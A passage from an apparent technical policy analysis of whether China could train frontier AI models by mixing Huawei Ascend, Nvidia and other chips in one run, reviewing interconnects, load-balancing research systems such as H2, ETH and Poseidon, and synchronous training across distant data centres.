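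Huawei prefers to compare totals. Xu said the Atlas 950 would have 62 times the interconnect bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin rack, which is correct, but only because the Atlas has 114 times as many chips. Xu also predicted that the Atlas 950 would remain the world's most powerful supernode for years, but compared it only with Nvidia's products. Google already joins 9,216 of its own chips in one pod, though with a different kind of network.

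The new Ascends have plenty of bandwidth for their arithmetic speed. The 950 has 1 TB/s for 2 petaflops at 4-bit precision, and Nvidia's B300 has 0.9 TB/s for 13.5 petaflops, so the Ascend has 7.5 times as much bandwidth per operation and should spend less time waiting for data. But the same work takes more Ascends, so more data has to move between chips. Large supernodes may suit models with many experts best, because routing tokens between experts creates a great many tiny messages and the bandwidth of each link matters less.

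### Why unlike chips have to meet at the network

Nvidia builds NVLink ports into its GPUs, and Huawei builds UnifiedBus ports into its Ascend chips. Nobody can add either port to a finished chip. A new cable would not help, because the two systems format signals and address memory differently. In a Huawei supernode, all the chips' memory shares one address space, and a chip needs UnifiedBus circuits to answer requests for data in its memory. Nvidia GPUs lack those circuits, and Ascends lack the circuits to answer requests that pass through Nvidia's switches.

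An adapter could in principle connect through PCIe, the general-purpose slot that servers use for add-in cards. But Blablová and Rahman put the two-way bandwidth of PCIe 4.0 at 64 gigabytes per second (GB/s), compared with 900 GB/s for an H100's NVLink. Newer versions are faster, but the adapter would still be about as slow as an ordinary network card, which uses the same slot.

Ethernet and InfiniBand are therefore the first level at which Huawei and Nvidia chips can be connected. Xu said customers could link Atlas 950s by RoCE or by UBoE, Huawei's method of running UnifiedBus over Ethernet switches. Huawei recommends UBoE because it has lower delay and needs fewer switches. An operator who wanted to add Nvidia servers would probably have to choose RoCE, which those servers' network cards already support.

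American chips have the same problem. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, connected a server of eight Nvidia H200s to one with eight AMD MI325Xs. NVLink connected the Nvidia chips to each other, and AMD's Infinity Fabric connected the AMD chips, but all traffic between the two servers went through network cards.

### Rival Chinese standards

Chinese makers don't use a common supernode link either. Almost every major computing vendor, including Huawei, Lenovo and Sugon, showed a supernode at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 (China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026)). A representative of the server maker Inspur said there that chipmakers, internet companies and telecom operators had not agreed on a common standard for linking GPUs (Jiemian News' *From chips to systems* (2026)).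 Server makers often have to coordinate the parts case by case.

Huawei has made the most ambitious attempt at a common standard, publishing the UnifiedBus 2.0 specification in September 2025 and inviting other companies to build products with it. A revision in May 2026 widened its support for other hardware, according to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Deep Dive into Huawei Lingqu 2.0.1 Supernode Specification (Download Included)* (2026). Tom's Hardware doubted that other companies would adopt the design, partly because customers may not want to depend on one supplier for a whole data centre. Rival chipmakers have even more reason for caution, because they would be relying on a competitor's standard.

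Alibaba's Panjiu AL128 supernode uses ALink, which supports an international open standard called UALink. Alibaba Cloud says the system also supports several chipmakers' own protocols, including NVLink and UnifiedBus. The company does not describe different makes of chip exchanging data over one set of links, so this probably means a customer can fill a rack with one make or another. BestHub's *Unlocking AI Scale‑Up* compares other designs, including OISA, which China Mobile leads. Tencent's design, ETH-X, is aimed mainly at inference, according to *China's supernode boom sends warning to Nvidia*, while Huawei's CloudMatrix is aimed at training.

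A common interconnect standard would help future chips more than the stock China already has, because a finished Ascend 910C or H20 keeps the ports it came with. It also would not make the chips equally fast, so a tensor-parallel group of chips from different makers would still run at the speed of its slowest chip.

### Two routes between unlike chips

Once the chips are on the same network, software can move data between them through the host (the server's main processor and memory) or directly from one chip's memory to another's.

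On the host route, the sending chip copies its data into the server's main memory. The processor sends it over the network to the other server's main memory, and the receiving chip copies it from there. Nearly any accelerator can do this, because each maker only has to support copying between its own chip and main memory. This adds two copies and extra work for both processors.

On the direct route, each chip registers part of its memory with the RDMA driver so that the network card knows the physical addresses. The two servers exchange those addresses and the keys that grant access, and the network cards then move data directly from one chip's memory to the other's. The main processors set up connections and handle errors, but the data doesn't pass through them. This requires every chipmaker involved to let network cards reach its chips' memory.

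Tang and colleagues used their DiComm library to time the direct route and the host route between different makes of chip. The direct route cut the delay by a factor of 9.94 on average, and by between 1.79 and 16 depending on message size. Part of that gain comes from the network protocol, because the host route used TCP/IP, the ordinary internet protocol. The gap would have been smaller if the host route had used RDMA.

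Using the network card closest to each chip in the server also raised throughput. With eight chips sending at once, the measured speed from chip A to chip B, a different make of accelerator, rose from 5.5 to 9.6 GB/s per chip. The higher speed is about a fortieth of the 0.4 TB/s that Huawei specifies inside a CloudMatrix.

The effect on a whole training run was much smaller. Tang and colleagues trained a 100-billion-weight model on 384 chips of type A and 1,024 of type B. Each training step took 10.1% longer when the data went through the host, which would add about ten days to a run planned for 100 days. The slowdown is far below tenfold because the chips spend most of each step on arithmetic, and many transfers happen while they are calculating.

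Hu and colleagues also found that the direct route clearly outperformed the host route. With the direct route, their mixed pair of servers reached 98.2% of the Nvidia server's throughput on one small model and 94.4% on another, apparently measured per GPU. The AMD server alone was slightly slower than the mixed pair on both models. Compared with the average of the two servers running separately, mixing lowered throughput by roughly half a percent on the first model and under 2% on the second.

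That is encouraging, but the test used 16 GPUs, models of 7 and 8 billion weights and 500 training steps, and the team had to fix frequent hangs first. Tang's test was much larger, but its four chip types are unnamed, so it doesn't show that the direct route works between Ascend and Nvidia chips.

### Where to put the boundary between makers

Tang's model, for example, has 96 layers and represents each token by 8,192 numbers. Suppose it processes one sequence of 4,096 tokens, with two bytes per number.

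The output that crosses a pipeline boundary comes to:

4,096 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 67 MB

The returning gradient is the same size, which makes 134 MB in total.

Now take a tensor-parallel group of four chips. At four all-reduces per layer, they need 384 for the whole model, and each one combines partial results of the same 67 MB. In the usual ring method, where each chip passes pieces of the sum to its neighbour, each of the four sends 1.5 times that amount:

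4 chips × 101 MB × 384 = 155 GB

Traffic inside the tensor-parallel group is more than 1,100 times the traffic across the pipeline boundary. A training step of 4 million tokens, as in Tang's test on 1,408 chips, has about a thousand such sequences, so it moves 134 GB across the boundary and 155 TB inside tensor-parallel groups.

Suppose the tensor-parallel group had two chips from each maker. In each all-reduce, each pair would have to send its 67 MB partial sum to the other pair. At 10 GB/s per chip, close to the speed that Tang and colleagues measured, this takes 3.4 milliseconds, so the sequence's 384 all-reduces take 1.3 seconds. Chips A and B each process about 140 tokens per second on this model, so the group of four needs about 7.3 seconds to process the sequence. The exchange would add about 18% to that time even if the network worked perfectly, and the chips would mostly be idle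 during it. The 910C's supernode links could carry all of the group's traffic in about a tenth of a second.

When the boundary falls between layers, the four chips on each side need about 1.7 milliseconds to send the data forward and the same to send the gradient back. They can work on other sequences in the meantime.

The other option is to give each maker's chips complete copies of the model, which exchange gradients once per step. For 100 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 200 GB in each direction, regardless of batch size. Traffic across the pipeline boundary grows with the batch, from 67 GB each way at 4 million tokens to 200 GB at about 12 million, so complete copies need less traffic only for batches larger than that. The copies must also stay identical even though different makes of chip round differently.

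Running complete copies of the model on both makes of chip would need an all-reduce that includes both, and Tang and colleagues judged a fast one extremely hard to build. Hu and colleagues built a version in which each maker's chips first combine their own results and the two groups then exchange totals. But in their tests they mixed makes only across pipeline boundaries, because they expected unpredictable delays elsewhere.

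## Splitting one training run among unequal chips

Even when different kinds of chips can exchange data, they still have to finish their parts of each training step at the same time. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 chips of speed 1 and 1,000 of speed 0.5, and every chip gets an equal share of the work. The fast chips wait for half of every step, so all 2,000 chips in effect run at speed 0.5. Together they produce 1,000 units of work, the same as the fast chips would produce alone. If each chip gets work in proportion to its speed, they all finish together and produce 1,500 units in the same time.

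With equal shares, a small group of slow chips does real damage:

| Slow chips added to 1,000 fast ones | Output with equal shares | Output with proportional shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 550 | 1,050 |
| 500 | 750 | 1,250 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

If slow chips run at a fraction s of the fast chips' speed, splitting the work equally among all the chips is faster than using the fast ones alone only when there are more than (1 − s)/s slow chips for each fast one. That threshold is one for half-speed chips and nearly six for Nvidia's H20, which has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed.

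If each chip gets work in proportion to its speed, adding chips always speeds up a run in theory, but the gain depends on how much computing power they add. By Zakaria's count, all the Ascend 910Cs in China equal 499,000 H100s and Alibaba's T-Head chips equal 70,500. Adding the T-Heads to a run on the 910Cs could raise its speed by 14% at most, and the run would get slower if mixing wasted more than 12% of the combined output. Adding the 452,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled Nvidia chips could almost double the speed, and the run would still be faster as long as the mixed cluster kept at least 53% of its combined output. So a national effort has a good reason to combine Nvidia and Ascend chips in one run but little reason to add the smaller makers' chips.

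### Why proportional shares are hard to achieve

Engineers can't work out a chip's share of a training run from its specifications. In *MemX*, Meng, Sun and Zhu (2026) compared two accelerators from different makers, called X and Y, whose specifications match those of Biren's BR104P and Huawei's Ascend 910B. By their specifications, X is 1.17 times as fast as Y, but it was about 1.9 times as fast when training Llama 2-7B, a small model with 32 layers, because X's software was better tuned. Splitting the layers in proportion to measured speed would therefore give X 21 layers and Y 11.

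That split crashed because 21 layers need more than X's 32 GB of memory. The split that fitted put 8 layers on X and 24 on Y, almost the reverse of the split that would have matched their speeds. X finished its 8 layers in about 41% of the time Y needed for 24, then waited. Meng and colleagues report that the pair delivered 55 teraflops, compared with 70 for X alone and 86 for Y alone, and conclude that it wasted 65% of its combined 156.

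This probably overstates the loss. Y was busy throughout, so it alone should have delivered close to 86 teraflops. The 55 figure therefore looks more like an average per chip than a total. If so, the pair delivered about 110 teraflops, or 70% of the combined figure. (The standalone rates also seem inconsistent with the claim that X is 1.9 times as fast.) On either reading, memory determined the split and left the faster chip idle more than half the time.

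This mismatch has become more common. Nvidia's older data-centre chips had about 4 teraflops per gigabyte of memory, so a chip that was twice as fast could usually hold twice as many layers. The H100 has 12.4 teraflops per gigabyte and the H20 has 1.5. The chips in China's stock are spread across this range, and the most numerous, the H20, is at the bottom.

Recomputation saves memory by doing extra arithmetic. A chip normally keeps the intermediate results of the forward pass because the backward pass needs them. With recomputation, it discards them and calculates them again later, which adds about a third to the arithmetic if done for every layer. Meng and colleagues use recomputation heavily on chips that are short of memory and sparingly on the others.

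Ordinary pipeline parallelism also can't divide a layer between stages. If a 32-layer model runs on eight stages, four of speed 1 and four of speed 0.5, the perfect split is 5.33 layers for each fast stage and 2.67 for each slow one. The nearest whole numbers are 5 and 3, so the slow stages need 6 units of time instead of 5.33, and the pipeline takes 12.5% longer. More stages make the rounding worse, because each has fewer layers.

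Adding a pipeline stage for another type of chip lengthens the idle time while the pipeline fills and empties.

### Unequal layers or unequal data

Layer balancing gives the faster chips more layers. It suits a cluster with chips from several makers because all the chips form one pipeline, and different kinds of chips exchange data only at the boundaries between pipeline stages. Hu and colleagues used it in their test of AMD and Nvidia chips. They put 17 layers of one model on the Nvidia chips and 15 on the AMD chips, and for the other model they put 16 on Nvidia and 12 on AMD.

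Data balancing gives the faster chips more text. Engineers build several complete pipelines, each with its own copy of the model, and vary how many text sequences each one processes per step. Memory matters much less here, because each pipeline processes its text in small portions called micro-batches. Memory use depends mostly on the size of one micro-batch, and a faster pipeline processes more of them.

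A batch of data can also be divided more finely than a model's layers. If one pipeline is twice as fast as another, a batch of 1,024 sequences can be split 683 to 341, and the two would finish within about 0.1% of each other. DeepSeek's published models used batches with at least 48 times as many sequences as the model had layers, and at least 251 times as many for DeepSeek-V3.

The averaging step has to change too, because a pipeline that read twice as much text should count twice as much. With n₁ to n_P as the numbers of sequences that each of P pipelines processed, the combined gradient is:

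g = (n₁g₁ + n₂g₂ + … + n_P g_P) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_P)

The drawback of data balancing is communication. The pipelines have to combine gradients for the whole model after every step, and the pieces don't line up if the pipelines divide their matrices differently. For example, one chip may hold a whole matrix while its counterparts in another pipeline each hold half. Kumar, Temura and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simulating LLM training workloads for heterogeneous compute and network infrastructure* that such pieces need reshaping before the chips can add them up, but that unequal numbers of layers alone don't cause this problem.

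In a cluster with chips from several makers, data balancing also needs an all-reduce that spans them, which the makers' own libraries cannot perform. *HetCCL* (2026) presents a library meant to do so. Until such a library works at scale, data balancing, the better method for evening out the load, relies on the kind of communication that mixed chips do worst.

### H2's model of a training step

Tang and colleagues' system, H2, uses layer balancing. Each pipeline stage contains only one type of chip. The chips with the most memory run the earliest stages, which have to store the results of many micro-batches while waiting for the backward pass. H2 can also set the degree of tensor parallelism and turn recomputation on or off separately for each type of chip.

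To choose among the possible arrangements, H2 estimates how long one training step would take under each:

T = the largest value, over all stages i, of [ b × Cᵢ + Uᵢ + α × (sum of Cⱼ over all other stages j) ]

Here b is the number of micro-batches each copy of the model processes, and Cᵢ is the time stage i needs for the forward and backward passes of one micro-batch, including any recomputation. Uᵢ is the time stage i needs to update its weights, including any wait for gradients. The last term is the pipeline gap. The factor α depends on the order in which the stages work. It is 1 for the ordinary schedule that Tang and colleagues used, and 0 for newer schedules that fill the gaps with other work. H2 picks the arrangement with the smallest T that fits in every chip's memory.

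In the 32-layer example above, let one unit of time be what a fast stage needs for one layer. The slowest stage takes 6 units per micro-batch, and the other seven take 38 between them. With 32 micro-batches and no allowance for the update, a step takes:

32 × 6 + 38 = 230 units

The gap accounts for 38 of those units, or 17%. With only 8 micro-batches, the step takes 86 units and the gap's share rises to 44%, so long pipelines need large batches.

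### What H2 achieved

Tang and colleagues trained a 100-billion-weight model on clusters with up to four types of chip. They first measured each type alone, on 256 chips with a batch of 2 million tokens.

| Chip | Memory | Peak speed compared with an Nvidia A100 | Tokens per chip per second | Way of saving memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 GB | 0.5 to 1 times | 136.9 | None |
| B | 64 GB | 0.5 to 1 times | 143.7 | Recomputation |
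| C | 32 GB | Under 0.5 times | 46.2 | Recomputation |
| D | 32 GB | 1.5 to 2 times | 99.5 | Moving data to the server's main memory |

They then defined a speedup ratio, which compares the mixed cluster with the sum of its parts:

speedup ratio = (N × t) / (N₁t₁ + N₂t₂ + …)

N is the total number of chips and t is the number of tokens each processes per second in the mixed run. N₁ and t₁ are the number of type-A chips and the speed of each when only type-A chips are training, and so on for the other types. A ratio of 100% means that mixing did not reduce throughput.

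With 256 chips each of types A, B and C, 768 in all, the ratio was 109.03%. With 256 of each of the four types, 1,024 in all, it was 104.29%. These runs used batches of 6 million and 8 million tokens, the sum of the batches that each type had used alone. When Tang and colleagues kept the batch at 2 million tokens, the ratios fell to 89.56% and 77.45%.

The formula accounts for almost all of that fall. A batch of 2 million tokens is about 500 sequences. If the cluster trains four copies of the model, as in most of the single-type tests, each copy gets 125 sequences, each treated as one micro-batch. With four chips per stage, 256 chips make 16 stages per copy and 768 chips make 48. A 48-stage pipeline is busy for 125 / (125 + 47), or 73%, of the time with 125 micro-batches, and for 89% with three times the batch. The formula predicts that the smaller batch lowers throughput by 18%, which matches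 the measured fall. With four chip types, the predicted fall is 25% and the measured fall was 26%. The number of copies and the chips per stage are assumptions, but the agreement suggests that most of the loss came from the length of the pipeline and little from differences between the chips.

Results above 100% reflect how badly some of the chips did alone, not an advantage of mixed clusters over uniform ones. Chip D appears to be the one Tang and colleagues describe as having 512 teraflops and 32 GB. Training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token, so chip D's 99.5 tokens a second come to 60 teraflops, or 12% of its peak. Chip A, with 182 teraflops and plenty of memory, reached 45% of its peak.

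In a mixed run, the chips with more memory can take the stages that need the most memory, so the other chips can avoid recomputation. Tang and colleagues describe a cluster of 384 A chips and 1,024 B chips in which the A chips took the early stages. This let the B chips turn off recomputation and split their matrices among fewer chips, and both types worked closer to their potential.

Mixing chips still helps anyone who owns many chips with too little memory. The smaller Chinese makers' chips often have this problem, and the H20s could supply the memory. But a lab with enough Ascend 910Cs would see no such gain, because a cluster that already suits its model has little wasted capacity for other chips to recover.

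Tang and colleagues also tried giving all the stages in that cluster of A and B chips the same settings. Each step took 26.4% longer than with H2's plan, although the two chip types were within 5% of each other in speed when measured alone. Chips of similar speed still need different settings if their memory differs.

### ETH and Poseidon

Two newer systems, from overlapping groups led from the University of Macau, handle unequal chips in opposite ways. In *ETH*, which appeared in October, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue for data balancing. They used three versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B, the B2 (376 teraflops, 64 GB of memory), the B3 (313 teraflops, 64 GB) and the B4 (280 teraflops, 32 GB).

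Yu and colleagues first measured how well two earlier systems, Metis and HexiScale, balanced the load on clusters of B2s and B3s by dividing up a model's layers. Under HexiScale, the slowest chip took 1.34 times as long as the fastest for a model with 350 million weights. For one with 175 billion, it took 1.92 times as long, and as much as 32% of the cluster's computing power was idle. When they removed the memory limit in their calculations, the ratio stayed between 1.09 and 1.13 at every size, so memory was the main cause of the imbalance. Much of the rest arose because work could only be moved in whole layers. In their example, a 40-layer model on eight stages has five layers per stage, so moving one layer changes a stage's work by 20%.

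With data balancing, the ratio stayed between 1.09 and 1.17, even with a much worse mismatch between memory and speed. ETH also balances layers within each pipeline and regroups the gradients into matching blocks before the pipelines combine them. It trained up to twice as fast as HexiScale and 1.2 to 1.84 times as fast as Metis, but its advantage depends on batch size. On a 13-billion-weight model, ETH was 2% to 10% faster than the older systems with four sequences per step and 44% to 64% faster with 4,096.

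In one of their smaller tests, Yu and colleagues compared ETH's best plan with a simpler one, in which each pipeline contains only one type of chip. On a mix of Nvidia A100s and RTX 3090s, a gaming card, the simple plan matched ETH's for two of the five models, but ETH's plan trained the other three 1.17 to 1.36 times as fast. An engineer joining Nvidia and Ascend chips could use the simple plan and give each maker's chips their own complete copies of the model. Judging by this test, that would lose between nothing and about a quarter of the throughput, before counting any extra time spent combining gradients between the two makers' chips.

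In *Poseidon*, Chen, Mo and colleagues (September 2026) kept identical pipelines and improved the layer balancing instead. They argue that the usual formulas for step time are too crude because they ignore the overlap between computing and communication, and found errors of up to 1.32 times. Poseidon replaces the formula with a graph of every forward pass, backward pass and transfer, and uses the longest path through it to estimate step time to within about 2% of the measured value.

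Under this more exact model, the best plan gives stages different amounts of time. Among chips of one type, the number of layers per stage should rise towards the middle of the pipeline and then fall, because early stages need spare memory and late stages have to wait for their first micro-batch anyway.

Poseidon was 1.05 to 1.94 times as fast as Metis on Ascend clusters, and up to 2.76 times as fast as HexiScale on a cluster of 40 Nvidia GPUs of three kinds. Chen and colleagues, in *Poseidon*, and Yu and colleagues both compared their systems with Metis and HexiScale, but not with each other's. Their speedups are relative to earlier software, so they do not show how much a cluster gained from mixing chips, which is what H2's ratio measures.

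### Which tests mixed makers

Only three of these systems joined chips from different makers, and two of those ran on 20 chips or fewer.

| Test | Chips mixed | Different makers? | Largest test, in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues (H2) | Up to four types, unnamed | Yes | 2,432 |
| Meng and colleagues (MemX) | Unnamed types | Yes | 20 |
| Hu and colleagues | Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X | Yes | 16 |
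| Yu and colleagues (ETH) | Ascend 910B versions, or Nvidia A100 and RTX 3090 | No | 1,024 |
| Chen and colleagues (Poseidon) | The same Ascend versions, or three Nvidia models | No | 88 |

Meng and colleagues simulated clusters of 40 and 60 chips, and the Poseidon team simulated up to 288, but simulations can't show the hangs and crashes that delayed Hu and colleagues so much.

The mixed pair nearly matched the Nvidia server in Hu's test, but this was the easiest case. The AMD chips alone ran at about 97% of the Nvidia chips' speed on one model and 92% on the other, so there was little imbalance to correct. Hu and colleagues warn that dividing the layers poorly can make the mixed pair slower than the slower server alone.

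Tests on versions of one maker's chip are useful for evaluating balancing methods, because a scheduler needs only the chips' speeds, memory sizes and bandwidths. But they don't cover the other difficulties, since all the Ascends used the same operators and communication library. After 2,000 steps on different combinations of Ascends, Yu and colleagues measured losses that differed by about 0.1%. No published test is described as using both Nvidia and Ascend chips in one run, although China has most reason to try that combination.

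### How far H2 is from a frontier run

H2's run on four types of chip shows how far the field is from the reference run. Its throughput was:

256 × (136.9 + 143.7 + 46.2 + 99.5) × 1.0429 ≈ 113,800 tokens per second

Training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token, 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. With 100 billion weights, that gives:

113,800 × 6 × 10^11 ≈ 6.8 × 10^16 FLOP per second

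10^27 / (6.8 × 10^16) ≈ 1.5 × 10^10 seconds, or some 460 years

The cluster would have to be about 1,700 times as fast to finish in 100 days. H2's largest test, with 384 A chips and 2,048 B chips, would still need about 150 years even if it matched the combined throughput of the two groups running separately.

Runs on one type of chip are much closer. At 30% utilisation, China Telecom's 8,192 Ascend 910Cs would take about 17 years, making that cluster about 27 times as fast as H2's.

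### What changes at 100,000 chips

The idle time in long pipelines would probably be the first thing to break. In H2's four-type cluster, each copy of the model would span 256 chips if there were four copies. On 100,000 chips there would be about 390 copies. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so its batch was at least 15,000 sequences, which would leave 39 for each copy. With 64 stages, H2's formula gives:

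39 / (39 + 63) = 38% of the time busy

So the cluster would spend more than half its time waiting, even with perfectly balanced chips. Engineers can reduce this waiting in several ways. A larger model needs more chips per copy and so fewer copies. A schedule that fills the gaps brings α close to zero. Putting 32 chips in each stage instead of four would cut the pipeline from 64 stages to 8 and raise the busy share to 85%, but those chips would need very fast links. Huawei's supernodes have such links, while many older domestic servers connect only 8 or 16 chips.

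Frequent failures also make careful balancing less valuable. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 loses one about every 26 minutes. A mixed cluster needs spare machines of each type, since a spare Ascend can't take over an Nvidia stage without a new plan. A chip that slows down, for example from overheating, also upsets the balance. Meng and colleagues add that memory use drifts during a long run, so a plan that nearly fills a chip's memory can crash the job after days of normal work. They recommend leaving some memory free on every chip, which slows training somewhat.

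Searching for a good plan should not be a serious obstacle. Poseidon estimated that checking every possible plan for 48 chips of three types would take more than 5,000 years, but its pruned search took 76 seconds for a simulated cluster of 288, and H2's took 12 seconds for 1,408. The time ETH's search takes grows with the cube of the number of chips, so going from 1,000 chips to 100,000 would take a million times as long. Engineers can avoid this by planning one block of a few hundred chips and repeating it. H2 already treats each group of 128 identical chips as one unit in the final stage of its search. A quick search would be useful mainly for making a new plan after failures. Measuring how each chip performs took up to two hours in Poseidon, but the measurements can be reused.

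The evidence has a more serious gap for large models with many experts. Tang and colleagues trained a model without experts, and ETH doesn't yet support the method that spreads experts across chips. The Poseidon team trained Mixtral, a small mixture-of-experts model, on 56 Ascends, where Poseidon was 1.06 times as fast as Metis. That was a much smaller gain than on most of the team's other models.

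Expert models offer another way to divide the work. *HeterMoE* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits each layer between old and new Nvidia chips. The newer chips handle attention, the step that relates each token to the others, and the older ones compute the experts. The older V100 ran the experts at 80% of the speed of the newer A40, but the A40 was 3.7 times as fast on attention for long texts. Replacing half of the A40s in a cluster with V100s preserved 95% of its throughput on average.

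That design would be attractive for China's uneven stock of chips, but the old and new chips have to exchange data in every layer. This exchange can take 30% to 50% of training time in mixture-of-experts models. Wu and colleagues assume links fast enough to exchange the data while the chips compute, but traffic between chips from different makers would have to use the ordinary network.

China Telecom's engineers gained 16% in speed by avoiding pipeline parallelism, the method that H2 and Hu's system use to join different kinds of chips. Training the same model on mixed chips would have to use pipeline parallelism and so would lose some of that gain, even before any other losses from mixing.

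Engineers would also have to maintain several sets of software at once. VTC News' *Chip nội địa phát triển* reports two estimates of the extra work. James Wang, who develops models at a research institute in Shanghai, expects moving existing training programs from Nvidia to Ascend to add at least 50% to his team's time and costs. An engineer in Beijing said that training an open model such as DeepSeek's on Ascend takes two or three people about an extra month, but a new design like Moonshot's Kimi K3 might take ten people more than six months.

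These estimates are for switching from one platform to another. A mixed run needs both versions at once, and every change to the model has to work on both before the run can continue. Six months is also longer than the run itself, so a state project starting from nothing would spend more time preparing the mixed run than training the model.

### The search for a larger mixed run

Each of China's biggest publicly known training runs appears to use one type of chip. China Telecom used only Ascend 910Cs. Global Times' *China’s full-stack AI ecosystem matures* reports that ByteDance's research division has pretrained its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips, but it doesn't name the maker. Alibaba is using its own T-Head chips to train its next models, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số*.

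The largest of these runs is Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Meituan hasn't disclosed who made them, so a mixture is possible. It is unlikely, though, because the company would have had good reason to advertise training on several makers' chips at that scale.

Scarcity alone hasn't led the labs to mix chips, at least in public. Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese lab MiniMax, said in December 2026 that limited computing power was the biggest constraint on its new M4 model, and he gave the result 50 out of 100. MiniMax responded by redesigning the model to need less computation. Some labs may be mixing chips without disclosing it, especially if some of their hardware is smuggled.

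The closest thing to a larger mixed run is described in *Di-PS* by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), a group that includes members of the H2 team. They trained a 100-billion-weight model on a production system that, they report, has used up to nine clusters and more than 10,000 NPUs, a common name for AI accelerators that aren't GPUs. They report 6% overhead compared with training in a single cluster. They describe the hardware as heterogeneous, which could mean different makers, different versions of one chip or just clusters of different sizes. The clusters don't wait for one another at every step, so Di-PS is as much about training across distant sites as about mixing chips.

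## Training one model across distant data centres

Clusters in different cities can train one model together without waiting for each other at every step, as in Di-PS. They can also train in lockstep, like chips in one hall, if the links between them have enough bandwidth and a short enough delay. Spending more can increase bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, but the speed of light limits how far it can reduce delay, the time a message takes to arrive.

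### Delay and bandwidth

Light in optical fibre covers a kilometre in about 5 microseconds. A signal therefore needs about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 km, a little more than the straight-line distance from Beijing to Guangzhou.

The effect of that delay depends on how often the chips exchange data. For a 70-billion-weight model on 2,048 GPUs, Kumar and colleagues list 350 exchanges per training step for tensor parallelism, 8 for pipeline parallelism and 2 for data parallelism. If each exchange crossed 2,000 km, the delay alone would add 3.5 seconds to every step under tensor parallelism, but only 20 milliseconds under data parallelism. Tensor parallelism therefore has to stay inside one site.

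Data parallelism has the opposite problem, because its exchanges are rare but huge. In the same example they average 4.4 GB each, against 67 KB for the other two methods. Suppose two sites each hold complete copies of a trillion-weight model and swap gradients, at two bytes per weight, in every 10-second step:

10^12 weights × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10^13 bits

1.6 × 10^13 bits / 10 seconds = 1.6 terabits per second (Tbps) each way

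With N sites joined in a ring, each link carries 2(N − 1)/N times as much, which comes to 2.8 Tbps for eight sites.

A 10-second step is a reasonable assumption for the reference run. Training a trillion-weight model without a mixture of experts takes about 6 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so 10^27 FLOP is enough for about 170 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's extrapolation puts the largest useful batch for a run of that length at around 320 million tokens. That means about 520,000 steps of 17 seconds each over 100 days. With DeepSeek-V3's largest batch, 63 million tokens, each step would last 3.3 seconds and the link would need almost 5 Tbps.

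### Synchronous training over dedicated fibre

The simplest method is to lay enough fibre and train as usual. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an extreme case in which 4,800 km of fibre connects 23 American sites that together draw 10 gigawatts. The sites would pretrain a model with 72 trillion weights, using 50 times as much compute as the reference run. They would split every batch in proportion to their computing capacity and average the gradients after every step.

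Each training step takes about 5 seconds, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the sites to exchange gradients, so that the run takes at most 5% longer than on one site. The delay around the whole network is only 24 milliseconds. Sending the gradients takes nearly all the remaining time and requires 6,000 Tbps between neighbouring sites. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings.

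The trillion-weight example needs far less. If the chips sit idle during the exchange, and the exchange can take no more than 5% of a 10-second step, two sites need 32 Tbps. By Epoch AI's figures, one pair of fibres carries 51 Tbps (64 channels of 0.8 Tbps each), which would be enough. Digging a new 2,000 km route would cost about $106 million at American prices, but China's telecom carriers already own fibre between the computing hubs and might only need to add equipment at the ends and along the route.

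Long links also strain direct memory access between machines (RDMA). A sender has to keep a copy of all data until the receiver confirms its arrival. At 1.6 Tbps with a 20-millisecond round trip, that is 4 GB, about a thousand times as much as in a hall with a 20-microsecond round trip. If one packet is lost, simple network cards resend it and everything sent after it. This makes the packet loss on China's older networks a much bigger problem for synchronous training than for separate jobs.

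MIIT's research tasks for 2026 include developing equipment to link AI centres. The targets are 1.6 Tbps on a single wavelength of light, the same bandwidth as in the example above, and no more than 30 microseconds of delay in each device. Another task is to create a pool of AI centres in more than five of the national hubs, with at least three kinds of chip, that can resume an interrupted training run within minutes. These are targets for subsidised projects, and the ministry has not reported results.

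### What American companies do between sites

American companies have trained models across more than one data centre for several years, mostly over short distances. Google trained its first Gemini model in multiple data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, though the number of sites and the distances between them are unknown. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) described Google campuses about 15 and 50 miles apart, and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were also expanding their training from one site to several campuses. Data takes less than half a millisecond to travel 50 miles.

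Companies are testing training over longer distances and building networks for it. In May 2025 Nvidia tested synchronous training of a 340-billion-weight model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI. By then Nvidia had added support for training across several data centres to its NeMo and Megatron software. Microsoft says it wants to train models across distant regions of its Azure cloud. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told the publication Transformer that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres.

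Internet2, which runs the network linking American universities, is building a separate network for AI research. It will join five data centres over more than 3,400 km, with a total capacity of 138 Tbps. Internet2's engineers have sent 57.6 Tbps down one fibre pair over 300 km. That is more than Epoch AI assumed for a pair, but over much less than 2,000 km.

OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene alone, and no company has published the bandwidth it used between distant sites for a frontier run. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus until they need about 10 gigawatts. Long links between sites add points of failure and complicate the software for checkpoints and scheduling. A single campus also lets developers adopt a future training method that needs more communication. The main reason to spread out is that utilities can supply several medium-sized sites sooner than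 one enormous one.

### DiLoCo

Low-communication training lets the sites work alone for many steps and combine their results only occasionally. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which a Google DeepMind team led by Arthur Douillard published in 2023. One round goes as follows:

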